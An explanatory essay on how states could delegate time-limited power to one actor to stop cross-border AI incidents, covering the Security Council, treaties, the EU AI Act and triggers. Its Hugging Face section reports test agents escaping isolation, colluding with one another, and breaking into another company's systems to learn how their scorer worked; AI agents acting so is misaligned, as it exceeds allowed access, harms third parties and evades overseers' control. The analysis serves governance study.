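# Delegating Time-Limited Enforcement Power over AI Incidents to a Single Actor

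## What it means for one actor to enforce on behalf of others

In delegated enforcement, a group gives one actor the power to compel someone on the group's behalf. Governments already use it in several fields. For example, the UN Security Council has authorised single states to lead military operations. Applying it to artificial intelligence is a newer idea, motivated by the fact that AI systems operate across borders. A company can train a system in one country, run it on servers in another and sell it to users nearly everywhere, so the people the system harms and the people who can switch it off often live under different governments.

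An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes serious harm or an imminent risk of it. When an incident crosses borders, the states concerned could in principle authorise one state, agency or company to deal with it on behalf of them all for a limited time. As of late November 2026, no group of states is known to have done this. The available evidence comes from proposals, national measures, and older practice in peace operations, data protection and the pursuit of cybercriminals.

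Suppose water is leaking through the ceilings of a block of flats from a locked flat whose owner is abroad. The owners' association resolves that the caretaker may open the flat and close the valve, but must not touch anything else and must return the key by Sunday evening. The association is the *authorising body*, the collective that grants the power. The caretaker is the *delegate*, the single actor who receives it and acts for the others. The resolution is the *authorisation*, the legal instrument that grants the power, and its terms on the aim, permitted measures and limits are the *mandate*. Unlocking the door is *enforcement*, which means compelling someone to act or stop, or acting on their property (in the case of AI, their systems) without their consent.

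The absent owner's neighbours can vote to let the caretaker into his flat without his agreement because he accepted the association's rules when he bought it. The woman in the house next door never accepted those rules, so if the leak came from her kitchen, even a unanimous vote of the flat owners would not entitle the caretaker to enter.

Delegation is different from coordination, notification and unilateral action, though people often confuse them. In coordination, each party uses its own power to carry out a common plan, as when each owner shuts his own valve at noon. In notification, one party informs another, as when the tenant downstairs telephones the owner abroad. In unilateral action, someone acts without being asked, as when a neighbour forces the door. The neighbour may be right to do so, and the law may excuse him, but he represents nobody else and he alone is responsible for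 the broken lock.

Many of the arrangements that governments have for AI incidents, or that commentators want, are for coordinating or notifying. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, has a round-the-clock network that member states use to help one another with certain police matters. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a Rapid Response Network in which national AI safety institutes would share incident data within 24 to 48 hours, and agreements obliging regulators to respond "within their domestic capabilities". Under all of these, each state still uses only the powers it already has. The Grok scandal that prompted the Just Security proposal showed how far those powers reach.

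### The Grok images

In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them children. Users uploaded a photograph and told Grok to undress the person in it. By January 2026, governments on several continents were responding, and the measures Just Security lists varied greatly in strength.

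Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok in their own countries. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act. France widened an existing inquiry and raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries Grok. India demanded compliance reports. The European Commission, acting for the European Union's 27 member states, ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. This was the only order made on behalf of more than one country, and it did not stop any images. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

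xAI answered by blocking such images in the places where the law forbade them. It could confine itself to that because enforcement is territorial. A parliament can pass a law about conduct abroad, but its police cannot search an office in another country, and its regulator cannot block a connection there, unless that country consents. A regulator can try to make a company with local staff or assets change its product worldwide, though the company may well fight such an order in court.

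Just Security attributes the failure to stop Grok to a lack of infrastructure rather than of political will, and argues that nobody could have stopped it without multilateral coordination. There is reason to doubt the second claim, because xAI is an American company, and five months later the US government cut off worldwide access to another American company's models in one evening.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a review of that summer by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, as Rozenshtein recounted in *A Kill Switch for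 Frontier AI* (2026). The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used export-control regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement immediately by letter, but he considers it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. Almost 20 days later the department lifted the controls and reserved the right to reimpose them, without defining when it would.

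The June order had worldwide effect, but the department cited American national security and acted for the United States alone. The order does not prove that Washington could have ended the Grok scandal the same way, because export controls might have fitted Grok badly and American free-speech law makes content harder to regulate than software exports. The governments that banned or investigated Grok had good reason to act but little reach. The order does show that a developer's home government may have that reach. That government has no duty to use its reach for other countries, though, and when it does, it lacks the authority from them that delegation would supply.

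### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, a month after the Anthropic order, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning they could carry out long series of actions with software tools, and it had switched off certain safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the test environment, but agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of an advantage in the test. No one had asked them to do this. They obtained production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

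The July 16 date below comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the other dates come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. The right-hand column applies the ordinary rule that the operator of a computer system may stop what runs on it, while anyone else needs the operator's consent or a legal order. No court has ruled on the column's entries.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had legal power to stop the agents |
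|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal service during a test. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. | OpenAI, whose staff knew of the misuse |
| July 8–10 | Agents reached the public internet and found exposed Hugging Face credentials. | OpenAI, by its own account unaware |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. | OpenAI at the source, still unaware; Hugging Face inside its own systems only |
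| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model lay behind it. It had also reported the matter to law enforcement. | The same two companies; police could investigate but had no known operator to approach |
| July 20 | OpenAI determined that its agents' activity was likely related, told Hugging Face and began containment. | OpenAI, now aware |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly. | OpenAI; also a US court, if someone with a valid claim asked for an order |
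| July 23–29 | OpenAI shut down the research model's family in stages and stopped all training and use of the model itself. | As on July 21 |

OpenAI had come close to identifying the problem more than once. On July 5, its responders found that agents had taken control of the internal service. They took the service offline, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the unknown attacker had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

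Outside investigators checked part of this. Two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and published a joint report, also on August 26. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Because the investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

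OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, though METR states that, except where its text notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, lists many excluded subjects, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise went, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The numbers of agents therefore have outside support, but the evidence for what OpenAI's staff knew, and on which day, comes mostly from OpenAI.

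### Who could have acted

OpenAI could lawfully have stopped the agents at any point. Hugging Face, by contrast, knew of an attack but could only defend itself. It closed the holes, revoked credentials and rebuilt machines, but even if it had known where the attacker's computers were, it would have needed permission or a legal order to touch them. Its investigators could not use commercial AI models to process the attack logs because the models' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the investigators ran an openly available model on their own hardware. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* notes that a victim in this position may have legal duties to notify others before anyone knows who attacked it.

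Public authorities could do less than either company. Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, which left little doubt about jurisdiction, but no American agency had a clear power to order the test to stop. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the government, has no authority to restrict them, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An executive order of June 2 had created only a voluntary review before release, and Spencer Fane notes that it disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Export controls, which the June order used, govern the release of technology to foreigners. A test that a company runs on its own servers is hard to describe as an export, except perhaps to employees who are foreign nationals.

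The authorities acted only afterwards. By August 4, the attorneys general of 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its records, as Stan reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). By the end of September, someone had sued OpenAI, claiming it was responsible for its agents' conduct, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

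Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to fill this gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On November 26 the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As drafted, it might not have covered the breach that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but OpenAI was running a structured test on an unreleased model. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has also proposed a shutdown power for his state. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the state would step in only when the company cannot or will not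 act, and that its orders would stay in force during an appeal. The plan would also cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI publicly admitted the breach 13 days after its agents reached the open internet.

OpenAI cooperated as soon as it knew, so a delegate would have added little after July 20. Before then, a delegate could have helped only if someone had traced the agents to OpenAI, and nobody outside the company is known to have done so. The incident is therefore a better test of detection and of the decision to act than of compulsion. An operator that refused to stop would test compulsion, as would a loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct or stop it.

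### What an authorisation has to settle

Even for a single government, the design of such a power is unsettled. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when their use would be justified. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the June order and said that, for a proper shutdown, the government should state in advance what level of danger justifies one, give its reasons in writing, let the company challenge the order, and have outsiders test whether the judgement was sound. A delegate that acts for several countries needs all of these safeguards and more, since many of the people affected will have had no say in choosing it. Those who authorise the delegate have to answer eight questions.

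1. What is the source of the power, and does it bind the state where the system runs, or only the states that voted for it?
2. What triggers it? On July 16 the victim could prove an attack and could not say whose it was.
3. Who should be the delegate, given that the actor best able to stop a system may be the company that lost hold of it?
4. What does the mandate permit: an order to the operator, a block on traffic, entry into the operator's machines?
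5. Who commands the operation once several states and companies are working on it at the same time?
6. How long does the power last, and what has to happen for it to continue?
7. Why should states and companies outside the decision accept it?
8. Who is responsible if the delegate shuts down the wrong system, or damages a bystander's?

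## Who can grant the authority, and over whom

Nobody can delegate a power they do not hold, so a government can authorize a delegate to do only what its own officials could lawfully do. The same rule in property law means that a thief cannot make his customer the owner of a stolen car.

The power a government can delegate is mostly power over its own territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another country unless a rule of international law or that country's consent permits it. A state can also give its own companies orders about their dealings abroad, as the United States did with Anthropic in June.

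Suppose an American company loses control of an AI system that runs in data centres in Ireland, Singapore and Virginia, and the US government refuses to intervene. Ireland and Singapore can each authorise a delegate to disconnect the machines in their own territory, but not those in Virginia, where they have no authority. If fifty more governments signed the same authorisation, the delegate could act in their countries too, but still not in Virginia.

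Governments can build an authorisation in four ways. The table applies each of them to this example.

| Route | Whom it binds | Who can block it | What the delegate could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of the affected state | The consenting state, within the terms it set | That state | Ireland and Singapore, if each agrees |
| Treaty coalition | The states that joined the treaty | Any state, for its own territory, by staying out; members, as far as the treaty's voting rule allows | The same places, with the permission settled in advance |
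| UN Security Council under Chapter VII of the Charter | All 193 UN members | Any one of five permanent members, or any seven members who withhold their votes | All three sites |
| Union or federation acting by statute | Its member states, and companies that do business there | Enough members to defeat the statute; once it is law, no single member | The Irish site, and the company's sales throughout the union |

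### Consent of the affected state

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. Under these articles, an act that would otherwise violate a state's rights is lawful if the state validly consented to it and the act stays within the limits of that consent. Ireland could therefore let a foreign team into a Dublin data centre for three days to disconnect certain machines. If the team stayed a fourth day or copied customers' files, it would violate Irish sovereignty.

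An operation can still be enforcement against people inside a state when the state has consented to it. In 1997, a multinational force entered Albania with the government's agreement. *The Security Council and the Decentralised Military Option* (1997), a study of UN-authorised operations, still classes the mission as enforcement because the force had the mandate and the means to coerce people. Similarly, in an AI incident, the government might invite the delegate in over the objections of the company running the servers.

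That objection could succeed, because the rule about delegation also applies within a country. If the US government had invited a foreign delegate to stop the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, the invitation would have resolved any complaint under international law. But OpenAI could still have asked an American court which law required it to obey, and the government would have struggled to name one. For its consent to be effective in an emergency, a state needs a national law that gives its own authorities enforcement power and lets them share it.

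A company can also consent for itself, since it may let anyone into its own systems. On November 9, 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", which would cover a test like OpenAI's in July. But the companies control these mechanisms, and the declaration gives no outsider a right to use them.

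Consent works best when a system runs in one place. If it runs in twelve countries, the delegate needs an agreement with each. If one country refuses, the other eleven agreements still hold, but a working copy of the system may stay online there.

### A treaty among willing states

States can consent by treaty before an incident occurs, so the delegate does not have to seek each government's consent during the emergency. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted them. The same limit applies to consent given at the time of an incident.

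Members can, however, agree to give up their individual right to block. IPS Journal cites the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose members approve assessments of one another by "consensus minus one", so that no country can stop a decision alone. An AI treaty could have the same rule, and Ireland could then not keep the delegate out of Dublin by objecting alone. Many governments would probably hesitate to sign such a clause, since it would matter most when they wanted to refuse.

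Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, have drafted a much more ambitious treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training AI models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

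An Executive Council would govern the agreement, initially with the United States and China as its only members, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. But neither of the two members could outvote the other, so each could block any measure that needed the council's approval. The arrangement would work quickly against a developer whom both governments wanted to stop, but the technical body could do little if the developer were American or Chinese and its own government protected it.

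Article I of the draft would require each party to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent the development of superintelligence in states that stay out. The clause stops the parties from objecting to one another's measures, but it cannot remove the rights of a state that never agreed to it. Export controls and many economic sanctions raise little difficulty, because members would be using powers they already hold over their own trade. Scher and colleagues also envisage that members might disrupt a project directly, but the treaty alone would not make this lawful inside a state that refused consent.

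The history of nuclear weapons illustrates that gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea acquired them after joining and leaving. Scher and colleagues cite these cases and consider even one such failure unacceptable for superintelligence. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. Their draft is also meant to halt a line of research, possibly for decades, whereas a delegate in an AI incident might need power for a week.

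### The Security Council

The Security Council can give a delegate power over a UN member that refuses to consent, because states that join the UN agree that the Council acts on their behalf (Article 24 of the UN Charter) and that they will carry out its decisions (Article 25). If those decisions conflict with another treaty, the Charter takes priority (Article 103).

The Security Council's powers of compulsion are mostly in Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) explains. The Council first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then call for provisional measures under Article 40, decide on measures short of armed force under Article 41, or take military action under Article 42 if it considers the Article 41 measures inadequate. Article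 48 lets it assign enforcement to all UN members or only some of them, so it can choose a single state.

Article 41's list of example measures includes interrupting postal, telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication", and an order to cut a data centre's connections would fit those words well. The list does not mention entering a computer and altering what runs on it. Since the list is not exhaustive, the Council could argue that Article 41 covers such a measure, but it would be wise to spell the measure out.

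Whether a resolution is binding also depends on its wording. Security Council Report notes that resolutions under Chapter VII often contain non-binding passages, for instance where the Council "urges" someone to cooperate. Where the Council "decides" something, member states normally have a legal duty to comply. It is uncertain whether the Council can bind a company directly. It would be safer to oblige the company's home state to act, but that state would need a national law allowing it to give the company the order.

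#### Nine votes and no veto

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. Ten serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs at least nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. Any seven members can therefore defeat a resolution by not voting for it, since at most eight votes would remain.

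An abstention by a permanent member of the Security Council does not count as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes an operation can let it happen without supporting it. The International Court of Justice accepted this reading of Article 27 of the UN Charter in 1971. In November 1990, the Council authorised force against Iraq even though China abstained.

No rule requires a permanent member to abstain because its own company is involved. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore veto measures against OpenAI, and China could veto measures against DeepSeek. In the example, the Council's legal power extends to Virginia, but the government that refuses to intervene can veto its use.

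In the UN General Assembly, every member has one vote and no one has a veto. Its 1950 resolution "Uniting for Peace" claimed a role for it when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. But the Assembly can only recommend that states act, and a recommendation gives them no power over a state that refuses.

#### Why the Council authorises states

The drafters of the Charter intended members to sign agreements under Article 43 promising troops to the Council, but no member ever did. *The Security Council and the Decentralised Military Option* argues that a different system developed because powerful states guard their military strength and allow its collective use only where their interests are respected. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States supplied about 540,000 of the more than 700,000 coalition personnel, so it led the planning.

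An authorisation can give the delegate a power it lacks on its own. In 1966 Britain wanted to stop oil from reaching the rebel white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia through Mozambique, then a Portuguese colony, but it had no general right to halt other countries' tankers on the high seas. In April the UN Security Council authorised Britain to stop them at the approach to the port of Beira, by force if necessary.

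When the UN Security Council authorises states to act, they may still decline. In November 1996 the Council authorised a multinational force for the refugee crisis in eastern Zaire. The force, under Canadian command, assessed the crisis itself and decided not to intervene. The Council has no engineers or data centres of its own, so in an AI incident it would depend on a state or company that could also decline.

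#### Limits on what the Council can hand over

Danesh Sarooshi, in *The United Nations and the Development of Collective Security* (1999), applied the rule about delegation to the Council. The Charter limits the Council's powers, and a state that receives those powers from the Council is bound by the same limits. Sarooshi therefore argued that the Council must state the aim clearly enough to confine the delegate, keep overall authority over how the delegate uses the power, and require the delegate to report back. The Council must itself determine whether a threat to the peace exists.

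On this view, the Council could lawfully authorise a state to disconnect a particular model from public networks, with daily reporting, but not to use all necessary means to make AI safe, because that would let the state choose its own task.

Niels Blokker, in *Is the Authorization Authorized?* (2000), asked whether the UN Security Council may authorise states to use force, since no article of the Charter expressly provides for it. He accepted that practice had supplied a legal basis, but criticised authorisations so loose that the participating states could largely decide what they covered. In Resolution 678 on Iraq (1990), the Council allowed states to use all necessary means to enforce its earlier resolutions and to restore "international peace and security in the area". It set no end date and asked states only to keep it regularly informed. The United States and Britain relied on that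 resolution again when they invaded Iraq in 2003.

*The Security Council and the Decentralised Military Option* is more favourable, arguing that the Council was learning to control these operations and that states saw them as serving the UN's purposes. But it finds that the no-fly zones Western states imposed over Iraq in the 1990s lacked the same authority, because the resolution they relied on had not explicitly authorised force. Blokker also observed that mandates became tighter during that decade. Tight wording matters at least as much for an AI incident, because few diplomats could tell from a delegate's technical report whether the delegate had gone too far. A loose mandate without an end date would also be hard to withdraw if the delegate had a veto.

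### A union acting by statute

In a union or federation, the members accept in advance that a majority can bind them. Most of the European Union's market laws need the votes of 55 per cent of its member states, representing at least 65 per cent of its population, and a majority in the European Parliament. An outvoted country still has to comply. It can challenge the law in the EU's Court of Justice, but it cannot veto individual uses of the law. The same principle lets the US Congress bind California and Texas, but not countries outside the union, such as Ireland.

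The Court of Justice has limited the powers an EU institution may delegate. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, let two bodies under Belgian private law run a scheme that spread the cost of imported scrap metal among steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment, and in 1958 the Court annulled the decision against it. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could supervise strictly against objective criteria. Delegating wide discretion, it reasoned, would also transfer responsibility. The private bodies also had to meet the duties that would have bound the High Authority, such as giving reasons for decisions.

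In 2014 the Court relaxed this doctrine in a case much closer to emergency enforcement. EU law allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict short selling, which is selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall. ESMA could act if national regulators had not adequately dealt with a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability. Its measures lapsed after three months unless it renewed them. Britain argued that judging such a threat involved too much discretion for an agency. The Court disagreed, because the legislature had set criteria and limits, ESMA had to consult other bodies, and courts could review its decisions. It also stressed that the EU legislature had created ESMA as a public body, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private.

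An EU agency could therefore probably receive a similar power over AI incidents, limited to a defined threat and subject to a duty to consult and an expiry date. The Court would have more reason to apply *Meroni* strictly to a company. A company could carry out a shutdown that followed fixed specifications, but giving it the power to choose which systems to shut down would be much harder to defend.

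The EU already has a single enforcer for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Under the EU's AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce companies' obligations as providers of these models, and its AI Office handles enforcement. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

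This delegation has no time limit. It saves time because the 27 member states do not have to agree anew whenever something goes wrong. Taking the power back would be slow, because EU legislation normally begins with a Commission proposal, and the Commission would have to propose reducing its own role.

The Act also exempts some areas where incidents may occur: research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Commission would therefore have had a weak claim to authority over the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face intrusion, though its claim over GPT-5.6 Sol might have been stronger if OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market. The Commission also cannot send officials into a data centre in Virginia, and an American company that faced a large fine could withdraw its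 model from Europe and carry on elsewhere.

### Which routes are open now

On September 23, 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on the most advanced AI models. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibilities because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

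The United States took the opposite view. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as dpa-AFX reported in *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing good practice. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, Kratsios had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at an earlier Council meeting. Russia's representative also said that each state should decide on its own controls.

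China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). That is closer to what a delegate would need. But he also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony, and China would be unlikely to accept an American delegate on its territory. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, focused on testing, transparency and resilience, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to press reports of the meeting, none of the five permanent members asked the Council to authorise enforcement.

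The Council is also unprepared. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, a report from the same month, finds that the permanent members are not united enough even to create a subsidiary body for AI, and that nobody has properly worked out when an AI risk amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39.

The Council can therefore authorize action over an incident at an American company only if the US government wants help, and the same applies to a Chinese company and the Chinese government. Other cases are harder to predict. A government that rejects a permanent global regulator might still vote for one week of action against a criminal group's system in a part of a country that the authorities no longer control.

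Two days before the meeting, Finland and Norway had launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories at launch were leaders from 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, and the president of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Reports often overstate the number of countries, describing the call as a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 others. It remained open to other leaders. The call asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability, but it does not ask for a power to stop a system.

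The sponsors have left the form of the institution open. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico he would prefer a body within the UN like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, but did not want doubts about the UN to put countries off. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, also looked to the G7 and G20 as smaller forums. An agency like the IAEA would help establish the facts, but it would not replace the Security Council. When the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its nuclear inspection commitments, it reports this to the Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

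France and Britain were not on the September call's launch list but signed the Paris Declaration in November. Its signatories recognise the value of sharing information on serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but the declaration delegates no authority. The United States and China signed neither document.

Two routes are therefore usable today. Any state can invite a delegate onto its own territory, provided its national law lets it share the necessary power, and the European Commission can act against models on the EU market. A treaty coalition is legally possible and a group of governments is interested, but they have no text that gives anyone authority.

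The nine states that signed in Paris could each consent in advance to the same delegate, without waiting for a world agency, and pass the national laws needed to make that consent effective. The delegate could then act on servers in those nine countries within hours, but it would still need the US government's permission to act on the servers in Virginia.

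## What sets the power in motion, and who decides

Even if the nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration all agreed in advance to let the same delegate into their data centres, they would still need a rule about when it may go in. This rule, the *trigger*, sets out the facts that someone must find and the decision that someone must take before the delegate can use its power. The delegate has to wait while the damage spreads if the trigger is too strict, but a trigger that is too loose lets it cut off services that hospitals and banks rely on over incidents that turn out to be harmless.

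### A report, a finding and a decision

A trigger has three steps: a report arrives, someone checks the facts against a threshold, and someone decides whether to act. In the block of flats, a tenant calls about the water, the caretaker finds that it is coming from the locked flat, and the association votes to let him in.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI recognised the agents as its own four days later. In between, even a government with full power to order a shutdown would have had nobody to send the order to.

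Lawmakers sometimes propose or create bodies that can investigate an incident but cannot order anyone to stop. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill from House Republicans, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have no power to regulate or enforce. A new House caucus on AI safety has the same limit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rapid-response body whose members would use their contacts in industry and intelligence to assess what went wrong and inform Congress.

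The authorising body also has to specify who decides whether the conditions for using the power have been met, as the dispute over Iraq showed. In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and provided for the Council to meet if Iraq failed to comply. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the other members that the text contained no "hidden triggers" for the use of force. In March 2003 the United States and Britain concluded for themselves that Iraq had failed to comply, and argued that this revived the Council's 1990 permission to use force. France and Russia held that only the Council could decide how to respond. If an AI authorisation doesn't specify who decides, the delegate can decide for itself when its power begins.

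### Power granted in advance or case by case

An authorising body can grant the power in advance and let the delegate use it once certain conditions hold, or it can wait for an incident and vote on that incident alone.

Voting on each incident lets the members look at the facts before they commit, but it can be very slow. Haiti asked for an international force in October 2022, and the Security Council authorised one a year later. AI incidents can unfold much faster than that, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over three days.

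A decision about a single case can also be fast if few people have to agree to it. In June, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in one evening, because it used a power it already claimed to have and asked nobody else. The Institute for Law & AI calls the result a de facto licensing regime that the White House introduced abruptly, and considers legislation urgent. Anthropic could not have known beforehand what would trigger the order, and outsiders had no published threshold to judge it against. Advance authorisation would have improved predictability more than speed. It would improve both for a coalition of nine governments, which would otherwise need nine decisions.

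Even a careful delegate would cause many false alarms. Suppose that suspending a model costs its users $50 million and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $5 billion if one is on the way. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the delegate should act whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent, since 1 per cent of $5 billion is $50 million. But if it acts at a chance of just over 1 per cent, about 99 of every 100 suspensions will prove unnecessary. The delegate will look reckless most of the time, even though it follows a sensible rule, and governments that have not accepted this in advance will probably withdraw their support after the second or third false alarm.

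Critics have accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of both overreacting to outbreaks and waiting too long to act. Its director-general can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. In April 2009 the director-general declared one over swine flu within days of learning that a new strain was spreading, but the pandemic was milder than many had feared. In 2014 the WHO knew in March about an Ebola outbreak in Guinea but did not declare an emergency until August. These declarations lead only to recommendations. A mistaken AI shutdown would do more direct damage, so a delegate would face stronger pressure to hesitate.

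Some laws combine the two approaches. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise emergency wiretapping in certain intelligence cases without a court order, but must apply to a court within seven days. An authorisation covering AI incidents could similarly let the delegate take a mild, reversible measure, such as slowing a system down, on limited evidence, but require a vote or a court's approval for anything more serious.

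### An eight-question test

Granting power in advance requires a written threshold. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built one and then tried it on real cases. Their framework, which reflects the state of regulation in April 2026, is meant to show when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

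1. **Causation.** Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor of that?
2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude the incident, for example because it is military? The framework adds no exclusions of its own.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Has a model helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, left the developer's systems without permission? Has the developer lost control? Any of these is enough, even before anyone confirms harm.
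4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a cluster.
5. **Harm.** Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and does it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
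8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

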